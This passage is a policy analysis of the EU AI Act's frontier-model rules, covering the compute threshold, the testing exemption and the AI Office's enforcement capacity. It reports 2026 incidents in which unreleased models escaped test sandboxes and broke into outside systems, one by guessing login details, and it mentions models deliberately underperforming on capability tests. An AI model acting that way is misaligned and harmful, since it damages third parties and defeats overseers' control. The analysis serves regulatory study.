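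Capability tests would address the more serious problem of dangerous models that nobody has to report. The Commission could keep 10^25 as an early warning and add tests for particular abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help. A company whose model scored well would then have to notify the Commission, however little computation it had used. Published scores would also show companies above the threshold what evidence the Commission accepts that a model isn't among the most advanced. The tests would need frequent replacement, and changing any that were written into a delegated act would require another delegated act. The Commission could reduce that problem by describing the abilities in the delegated act and leaving the choice of test to guidelines, if the courts accepted such loose wording.

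Revising the guidelines is even quicker. The European Commission has said that its list of computation that companies don't have to count may change as technology evolves. Counting the teacher model's training would be hard to justify, though, because Article 51 refers to the computation used for a model's own training.

### What the Commission has done since April 2026

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a comment piece for MLex, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year in February, but it hadn't committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

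The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) confirms that the scientific panel appointed in June will advise on model classification. The Commission therefore now has experts to consult about a new compute threshold or a set of tests. Around the same time, the AI Office published answers to common questions, including how the threshold affects classification. The answers help companies apply the current rule but don't change it.

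The July amendment left the number alone, and no draft delegated act on the threshold seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Changing the threshold just before enforcement began would have left companies unsure which duties applied to them that summer, and the panel had only just started work. Those reasons have become weaker since August. The Commission also put off work on the criteria for designating models, which is hard to justify. A simple delegated act probably takes about eight months, so if the Commission started one now, a new threshold would apply from about August 2027, a year after enforcement began.

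## Does the Act reach models that are still in testing or used only inside a company?

The AI Act doesn't settle this. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but it has no rule for a model that breaks into somebody else's computers during a test, which happened several times in 2026. The European Commission believes it can act on at least some of these incidents. Some lawyers disagree, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

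### What the text exempts

The main exemption, Article 2(8), excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment did not change this wording. Parliament and the Council finished voting on it in June, before the first of the incidents became public.

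The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this kind of testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A planned trial of a delivery robot on a public street fits that definition, but an agent that breaks out of a simulation fits it poorly because nobody meant to test it outside the simulation.

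The exemption ends with either of two events, which the Act defines in Article 3 (Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* sets the definitions out):

- "Placing on the market" means making a system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. This involves supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge.
- "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's "own use in the Union".

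Article 2(8) refers to both models and systems being "placed on the market" or "put into service", but the Act defines putting into service only for systems. Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models. This mismatch causes much of the uncertainty about whether the Act covers models in testing or internal use, because Chapter V is about models.

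Article 3(63), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Under recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model counts as placed on the market if a company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The duties don't apply to a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

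The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combines these sentences into one rule, under which the exception for internal processes never applies to a model with systemic risk. That is the natural reading, but it doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that nobody has put into service.

*Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in April 2025 that companies and lawyers were already asking how the Act would apply during development.

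### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that unreleased models had left their sandbox, the closed environment where it was testing them, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to MLex (2026), the models did this without human direction. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

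More cases followed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's disclosure on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Meta also had an incident, and news emerged in early September that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

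An earlier case may matter more for the law. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report about the incident, as the AI Act required. That position makes sense only if the Act already covered the models, either because they were on the market or because the duty to report starts before release.

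### How the Commission responded

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August, days after the Hugging Face attack became public. Until then it could ask for information but not compel anyone to provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over some documents voluntarily, and the Commission worked on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

In late August the Commission sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this its first regulatory move under the Act. The requests covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing, and monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told the scientific panel that the security questions included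 whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

She was speaking on 9 October at a special meeting of the panel, which the European Commission had called to discuss loss of control, model monitoring and "recursive self-improvement" (AI that helps to build better AI). The experts warned that many incidents might be going unreported. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. According to the same report, the AI Office had found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests.

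In November the Commission asked the two companies more questions. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the exemption would probably be the companies' main defence.

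### The case that the exemption covers the incidents

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

The Act's wording supports him, because placing on the market and putting into service both involve a supply, and a company that loses control of a model hasn't supplied it to anybody. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around these two concepts, which makes it hard to apply to a model that never formally entered the market. He compared this with the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He suggested that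 with AI, regulators may need to ask what the company did to prevent that.

A Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

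The comparison is a good argument for adopting such a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains one. Neither definition mentions a model's effect on the market. The Commission could try to rely on the exclusion of real-world testing, since an agent attacking live systems is no longer in a laboratory. That argument is stronger for an exercise like Google's, in which the model was already finding information online, than for an escape from a closed environment. Even then, the Commission would have to show that breaking into a third party's network was the system's intended purpose.

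Still, a broad exemption could leave a company with no obligations under the AI Act for a model that had already harmed outsiders, provided it hadn't put the model on sale. Uuk told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating such a "regulatory black hole". EU courts consider a law's purpose when they interpret it, so this objection has some legal weight. Other EU laws still apply, because Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with them.

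### The case that internal use already counts

A different argument avoids the question of escapes by looking at what companies do with unreleased models every day. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets it out in a memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and loss of control in advanced AI. The main route runs as follows:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
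2. A developer that gives its staff an internal coding agent supplies a system for its own use.
3. To make such an agent useful, the developer has to connect a model to tools, code and computers, which turns the model into part of an AI system.
4. Under recital 97, a model inside a system that its provider has put into service counts as placed on the market, so Chapter V applies to it.

Pistillo also notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines give use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might qualify, and that it would decide case by case. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion by much the same reasoning. They think the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies.

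The argument depends heavily on recital 97. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Pistillo rejects a broad reading of recital 109 because a recital can't depart from an article. Relying on recital 97 is easier to defend, since it explains a term that the articles use. But a company could answer that Article 2(1) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models.

The definition also requires own use to be "in the Union", and an agent that works only for engineers in California isn't in use there. Pistillo suggests that access for staff in an EU office could be enough. The Act also applies to systems abroad if people use their output in the EU, for example when a developer shares an agent's research results with European colleagues. This would be hard to apply to the victims of a hack, who don't use the output in any ordinary sense. Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended" for use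 in the EU.

Article 2(6) contains a separate exception for AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this does not cover building the next commercial model, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. If it did, the exception would exempt much of frontier companies' internal work. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be exempt, but using an agent to speed up commercial development would not.

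The analogy is reasonable but not legally binding. As Pistillo acknowledges, the EU's data protection law describes scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work.

### The case that duties follow a model through its life

The Commission told Soares that providers must manage systemic risk across a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". One rule in Chapter V clearly supports the idea that some duties begin before release, because a company may have to notify the Commission about the compute threshold before training starts.

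It is harder to see how this works for a model that the company never releases. If the model isn't on the market and nobody has put it to use, there may be no provider whose duties could extend back to the development phase. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code of Practice covers development, but only for models already within the Act's scope. Stan reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that power is also limited to models within the Act's scope.

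For models that do go on sale, life-cycle duties can be reconciled with Article 2(8). The exemption would protect the experiment, but after release the Commission could examine whether the company had assessed and reduced the risks that the experiment revealed. If a model escaped in July and its maker released it in September, the escape would be evidence about the September risk assessment.

An unreleased model may also legally count as being on the market if an earlier version is, because the Commission treats everything built on a single pre-training run as the same model. For the models in these incidents, whether such a version was already on the market could therefore matter as much as the meaning of "testing".

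### Three cases

The table applies each argument to a frontier model above the compute threshold.

| Case | Broad exemption | Internal use counts | Duties follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model in a test | Outside the Act, even after an escape | Usually outside, because nobody has put it to work | Inside if an earlier version is on the market, or after release |
| Unreleased model doing company work | Outside if the work counts as development | Inside if the use is in the EU and not purely scientific | Inside if an earlier version is on the market, or after release |
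| Released model in a new test | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The Hugging Face attack most closely resembles the case of an unreleased model in a test. Pistillo's argument is less helpful to the Commission in this case because it accepts that testing before internal deployment falls outside the Act. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) leaves open which activities this exclusion covers, including whether it covers further training after pre-training. Unless OpenAI's staff were already using the models for other work, the Commission would do better to argue that duties apply throughout a model's life, or that the exemption ends when a model escapes.

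Internal use matters most when a model does company work. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Kwon and Casper explain that such use can be riskier than a public product because companies often run versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. There may also be no clear moment when testing becomes work, since an engineer who tries out a new agent on real code is both evaluating it and getting a job done.

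Article 2(8) no longer protects a company once its model is released, because it covers only activity "prior to" release. The company might argue that the version in the test, perhaps with its safeguards removed, was a different model, but the Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise. MLex describes the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased, while Euronews described Anthropic's only as "recent". If Anthropic's model was already on the EU market, the Commission would have a much easier case against Anthropic than against OpenAI.

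### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The Code is clearer than the Act about the period before release. Under Measure 1.2 of its safety chapter, signatories assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and they evaluate a model again when, for instance, it gets more computation or new tools. Under Measure 4.2, they may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A signatory whose agent escapes should therefore reconsider whether to continue, even if release is months away.

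The duty to report serious incidents also covers the model's whole life cycle. Kwon and Casper read it as applying to serious cybersecurity breaches even if the company never releases the model. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and this risk may appear inside the company first.

Regulators still see much less of an internal model than of a released one. The detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the company places the model on the market. Before that, the AI Office mainly has the company's general safety framework. Kwon and Casper add that the company decides whether a change to a model is important enough to require a new assessment. If a developer adjusts an internal agent every week, small changes could add up to a large one without ever triggering a new assessment.

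Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping these commitments. He thought regulators could also state which safeguards they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. This would be practical while the legal question is open. But the Code can't extend the Act, so if Article 2(8) exempts a test, breaking a voluntary promise about that test doesn't create a legal basis for a fine. Meta, one of the companies with an incident, refused to sign the Code in 2025.

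### Change the law or enforce it?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption. He told MLex that the Act "would need to be updated" if the exemption is broad enough to cover models that escape. He rejected the Commission's case-by-case approach as "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the risk begins when the technology is available, before any public launch.

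Scannell went further and said that the Act is "not enough to regulate frontier AI models", particularly on cybersecurity. He was wrong to tell MLex that the AI Office can't restrict a model's access to the European market, because Article 93 allows the Commission to require this. His criticism is stronger for an unreleased model, since there is nothing on the market to withdraw.

The Commission doesn't want new rules. Virkkunen considers the existing ones adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), and a spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the original Act, also believes the legal powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them, and called for clearer rules and fines that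 deter violations rather than a ban on research. Uuk wants firmer enforcement too, and has argued that information requests are only a first step. The open letter to EU leaders in November asked the Commission to follow them with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

These positions are closer than they look, because Lagodinsky's call for an amendment is conditional. Guidelines could meet his first request within months, though they wouldn't bind the courts. Changing Article 2(8) or the definition in Article 3(63) would require a new law.

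Nobody calling for a change seems to have published draft wording. The narrowest amendment would probably add a sentence to Article 2(8) that ends the exemption when a model leaves its test environment and affects outside systems. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but the duties would begin only after something had gone wrong. A broader amendment could apply Chapter V whenever a company uses a model with systemic risk internally, whether or not it plans to sell it.

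EU lawmakers could draw on American state laws for the broader version. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their frontier models and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Kwon and Casper point out that some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, a word that neither law defines. EU lawmakers would also have to decide how much internal use counts. A low threshold could bring ordinary experiments under the Act, including tests meant to find dangerous behaviour before release, while a high one would let companies describe months of daily use as research.

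## Can EU rules keep pace with frontier models, and what would speed them up?

The 2026 amendment took 250 days, which is quick for an EU law, but in that time Anthropic alone announced at least four new leading models. However, the EU needs to change a rule only when new models make an assumption behind it false. So far, this has happened more with the rules that determine which models are covered than with the duties of frontier developers.

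### The amendment and the models side by side

The table sets the main stages of the amendment beside what the leading companies announced at the time.

| Period | The amendment | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes it on the 19th | Google releases Gemini 3 on the 18th, and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Parliament and the Council work on their positions | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
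| April 2026 | Talks fail over Annex I | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the Council approve the deal | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use |
| July 2026 | The amendment enters into force | OpenAI discloses that unreleased models attacked Hugging Face |
| August to November 2026 | The Commission begins to enforce Chapter V | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

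METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its first estimates were almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about fourteen and a half for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later. Both figures are very uncertain (for the later model, METR gave a range of 6 to 98 hours), so the long-run trend is a better guide. In March 2025 METR found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate:

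growth during a procedure = 2^(months ÷ 7)

The length would slightly more than double during a procedure as short as the amendment's, grow more than fivefold in the 17 months that an average first-reading law takes, and grow almost fiftyfold in the time the original Act took. METR also found signs of a faster trend from 2024, with the length doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow fourfold even in 250 days.

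AI's ability to attack computers has sometimes advanced in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That lead is almost as long as the EU needed for its amendment.

The US government acted much faster than the EU that summer. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and by 15 June the US administration had restricted access to it and to Claude Mythos 5 for users outside the United States, including Europeans.

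The EU's speed has varied a lot with the type of response. The ban on nudification apps began to apply about eleven months after the Grok scandal. Almost two years after DeepSeek's R1 exposed a weakness in the compute threshold, the Commission has not published a draft change to the threshold. After the Hugging Face attack, the Commission took only about a month to send questions to developers, because it could use powers it already had.

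### What holds the rules back

Without a new law, the Commission could start work on a delegated act about the threshold, update the criteria for designating models, or designate a model that the threshold misses. It doesn't seem to have done any of these, which suggests that the procedure for passing laws isn't the only cause of delay.

Procedure sets a minimum time for changing the rules, and it slows deregulation too. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies that wanted fewer rules are complaining about the pace of the EU's simplification drive. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS called the EU "hardwired" to create rules and poor at removing them. A delegated act is politically easier than a law, but it would take about eight months, roughly as long as the 2026 amendment did. Procedure therefore explains why a new threshold couldn't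 be in place within weeks of a decision to change it, but the Commission hasn't announced such a decision.

Disagreement among governments nearly kept binding rules for frontier models out of the original Act, and it delayed the 2026 amendment when negotiators couldn't agree on Annex I. It hasn't yet delayed new frontier rules, because governments have had no proposal to consider, but the Commission may be holding back because it expects them to disagree. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided by late September whether to regulate more. They were worried about the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries didn't follow.

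The pressure to deregulate is better documented. In July 2025, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules on general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission did not agree to a general grace period at that stage. *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (Kroet, 2025) reports that by November, after further criticism from Big Tech companies and the Trump administration, Virkkunen was promising "targeted amendments".

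The companies got the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models, so their pressure didn't weaken Chapter V. But it probably made the Commission less willing to strengthen that chapter. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) presented twelve simplification packages as saving about €17 billion a year in administrative work. A Commission that judges itself by such savings has little incentive to propose new duties for AI developers.

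Late standards had a large effect on the high-risk rules. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study of how the Act works in practice, describes slow progress on standards, guidelines and setting up national authorities. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* asked the Commission for a delay because the standards were missing. Missing standards haven't held up Chapter V, though, because developers can use the Code of Practice instead.

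The remaining factors are the Commission's priorities and its staffing. Outsiders can't easily tell which of them caused a delay, because an understaffed office has to postpone some of its work.

### The AI Office's staff and budget

Staff figures for the AI Office vary because they cover different units. The 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) covers only the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives 71 for two units, one for safety and one for regulation and compliance. By October the safety unit had about 40 people. More than thirty models are above the compute threshold, so the unit has little more than one person per model, and it also has to look for dangerous models below the threshold.

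More staff are on the way, but they may add little to the supervision of frontier models. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an expansion of 38 people, while Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 more positions in the two units during 2027. These may be largely the same posts. Thirty-eight is exactly the number of new posts implied by the Commission's 2025 estimate for the amendment (53 needed, 15 filled internally). If the figure comes from that estimate, the new staff will come with new work, mainly supervising AI systems.

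Recruitment is also slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article apparently from autumn 2025, gives several reasons. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Employees must be EU citizens, and the office faced pressure to balance nationalities. It still hadn't filled the post of lead scientific adviser, for which applications had closed in December 2024. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, to what seems to be the same job.

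Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is the obvious comparison for the AI Office. It started with £100 million, against €46.5 million for the AI Office, and had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay more than the usual civil service rates. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the institute does research and doesn't enforce a law, but enforcement adds legal work to the technical work, so this difference is little reason for the AI Office to need fewer people.

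Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's party, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks have since asked for 160 by 2030. Neither figure is backed by a public calculation of the work involved. The case for more staff is still strong, because the Commission has to check technical claims from more than 30 companies and may soon run its first formal proceedings.

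The AI Office can get some outside help. The scientific panel advises it, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. These channels could alert it to a problem that a company hasn't reported, though its staff would then have to investigate.

### Should the EU reopen the Act?

Many people who want strict control of frontier models don't want the EU to amend the Act now, partly because its duties are general enough to cover new kinds of systems. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, for example, applies to an AI agent as well as to a chatbot. In a Reuters interview carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Virkkunen rejected the complaint that the rules were already outdated, saying that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring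 risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that much of what Amodei described had been binding in the EU since August 2025. That is true of testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports. But Article 55 does not require companies to give evaluators desks, nearly the same access as internal risk staff or the freedom to publish their findings, all of which Amodei promised. It also does not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

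General wording therefore deals well with new kinds of risk, but it can't settle whether the testing exemption covers a model that escapes, and it can't require a company to get approval before release.

Supporters of the current law also point to the Code of Practice, which the AI Office can help revise and interpret without a new law. At a July meeting with signatories, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. These let a developer consider releasing a less safe model if its competitors have begun to do so. The Office told companies that they could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. This was a quick but limited answer to an important problem, because the clauses remain in place and companies outside the Code haven't agreed to follow it.

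Changing the rules can also reduce legal certainty. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a company that has built its compliance around one set of rules loses time and money when they change. With the high-risk rules, companies learned only days before the August deadline that the postponement had become law. A fixed timetable for changes would reduce the problem. But an unchanged law can also be unclear, as the dispute over testing shows. A short amendment specifying when the exemption ends would give developers more certainty than they have now.

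The most serious objection is that reopening the Act could weaken it. In EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), 52 experts and organisations urged the Commission that July to enforce the Act instead of reopening it. After the May 2026 deal, Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint statement with other rights groups, warned that the amendment "emboldens industry lobbying" and would make it normal to reopen protections. Parliament's attempt to delete Section A supports that warning, and amending Chapter V would expose frontier developers' duties to the same risk.

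A fast amendment would also invite an objection that rights groups made to the last one. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, sent before negotiations began, experts and organisations called the procedure "deeply flawed" and complained that the proposal went far beyond technical changes. That proposal cut duties, but to be consistent they would also have to object to a rushed law that added duties, unless an emergency justified it.

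Finally, many critics think the main problem is too little enforcement. Uuk reports that Voss said enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-moving field. He has a point, but no law would have let the Commission question companies much sooner. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began.

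For 2027, the case for enforcing the existing law first is stronger than the case for amending it broadly. The Commission hasn't yet tested most of its powers, and what it learns from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases would help lawmakers write better rules. But more enforcement can't fix a gap in the law. If the Commission loses in court over the testing exemption, extra staff won't help it supervise the activity the exemption covers.

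### Ways to speed up the rules

| Proposal | Legal step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wider delegated powers | A new law amending Article 97 and the articles to be updated | The Commission could use the power to cut duties, or the Court could annul its use |
| Triggers based on capability | A delegated act under Article 51(3) | Tests date quickly, and companies can game them |
| Scheduled reviews of the threshold | A public promise by the Commission, or a new law to make the dates binding | The reviews take place and change nothing |
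| A separate short law on frontier models | The ordinary legislative procedure | Lawmakers add exemptions or create conflicts with the AI Act |
| A stronger AI Office | More money in the EU budget; a new law for special pay or a separate agency | The office can't recruit or keep the specialists it needs |
| An international body | A political agreement, or a treaty if its decisions are to bind countries | The United States stays out |

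**Wider delegated powers** would mainly help update the content of the safety duties. Lawmakers could keep the basic duties in Article 55 and move some details, such as the minimum tests for cyberattack ability, to an annex that the Commission could update. This would save limited time, because delegated acts are slow too. Some other EU laws let the Commission put an urgent delegated act into effect at once, while Parliament and the Council keep the right to object afterwards. Article 97 of the AI Act doesn't. Adding an urgency clause could save about three months in an emergency, but companies might have to comply with a measure that Parliament then strikes down.

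**Capability triggers** need no amendment to the Act, so the Commission could start on them now. They would mainly catch strong models trained with little computation. The AI Office would need enough technical staff to choose the tests and notice when a model deliberately underperforms.

The Commission could promise to review the threshold every year, which would take little effort. The promise would be more useful if the Commission also had to publish its reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged. Lawmakers could go further and write a formula that changes the threshold automatically, but they would have to decide in advance whether the threshold should rise or fall.

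A separate law could avoid reopening the rest of the AI Act, though MEPs and governments could still weaken the new proposal. The EU took only 50 days to pass a short law delaying its sustainability reporting rules, but that law imposed no new duties on companies. A law on frontier models would more likely take the average 17 months, plus the time the Commission needs to prepare it. A short law would be a reasonable way to deal with a single question, such as models that companies use only internally. A full licensing system would probably need a longer one.

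Strengthening the AI Office is the quickest of these options that would help with several problems at once. Parliament and the Council agree the EU's budget every year, and the Commission can also move staff from other departments. Money alone won't solve the recruitment problem, because EU staff rules limit pay. The Office could pay outside companies and institutes to carry out tests, which Article 92 allows, but few experts can do this work, and many of them already work for the developers.

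An international body could deal with a problem that EU law can't, since the companies with the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese. Finland and Norway lead a plan for a body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the plan, and the EU supports it. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A monitoring body could start with a political agreement and share test results or warnings. Giving it binding powers would require a treaty. The EU would need a mandate from the Council to negotiate the treaty and usually Parliament's consent to conclude it, and other countries would have their own procedures. That could easily take longer than amending the AI Act. Without American cooperation, the body might also learn little about models before their release.

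### Where political leaders stand

Von der Leyen gave her clearest statement in the State of the Union speech of 16 September. She called on Europe to "pace the frontier", a phrase from Amodei's post four days earlier, and said that heads of leading companies wanted to slow down work on self-improving models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She called the AI Act "a crucial piece" of the guardrails but didn't announce a change to it.

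The list of initiatives in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) contains two voluntary measures on AI safety. The Commission would bring the main frontier companies together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts at pacing, and it would keep working with partner countries on testing, verification and early warning. The list also includes initiatives to develop industrial AI in sectors such as health, transport and defence.

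Reactions to the speech were mixed. Uuk told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had been unusually direct about the risks, but he still wanted "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an explanation of what Europe would do if a company couldn't show that its system would stay under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening digital rules.

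Vranken's criticism is fair about the Commission's general direction, though the amendment left the safety duties for frontier models in place. Uuk's criticism matters more for those models. A company can meet the Commission to discuss slowing down and then carry on as before, and von der Leyen didn't say what would happen if one did.

Virkkunen has consistently defended the present law. In April she said that the Act already covers AI agents, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks they pose (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). At a summit in September she argued that the United States was reaching similar protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). If she is right, European rules put companies at less of a disadvantage than critics fear. But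 she also wants a global agreement, and state laws don't give the EU a partner for one.

President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss it with Congress but expected this to take time. Congress can pass laws and pressure the president, but it can't negotiate a treaty in his place.

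The November open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, came from people who think the danger has grown sharply. Its signatories included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. They cited the hacking abilities of Mythos and attacks by AI systems on European computers. Yet their main requests were full enforcement of the current rules, the capacity to check companies' claims, and support for Canada's proposed board. None of these requires amending the AI Act, which suggests that even some of the most worried advocates see more to gain from applying the current law than from renegotiating it.

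As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have proposed any change to the Act's rules on frontier models. Some MEPs want to add liability provisions that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, and Voss says the Commission has neglected the subject. But MEPs can't formally propose such changes themselves, and in 2025 the Commission dropped its own proposal for an AI liability law.
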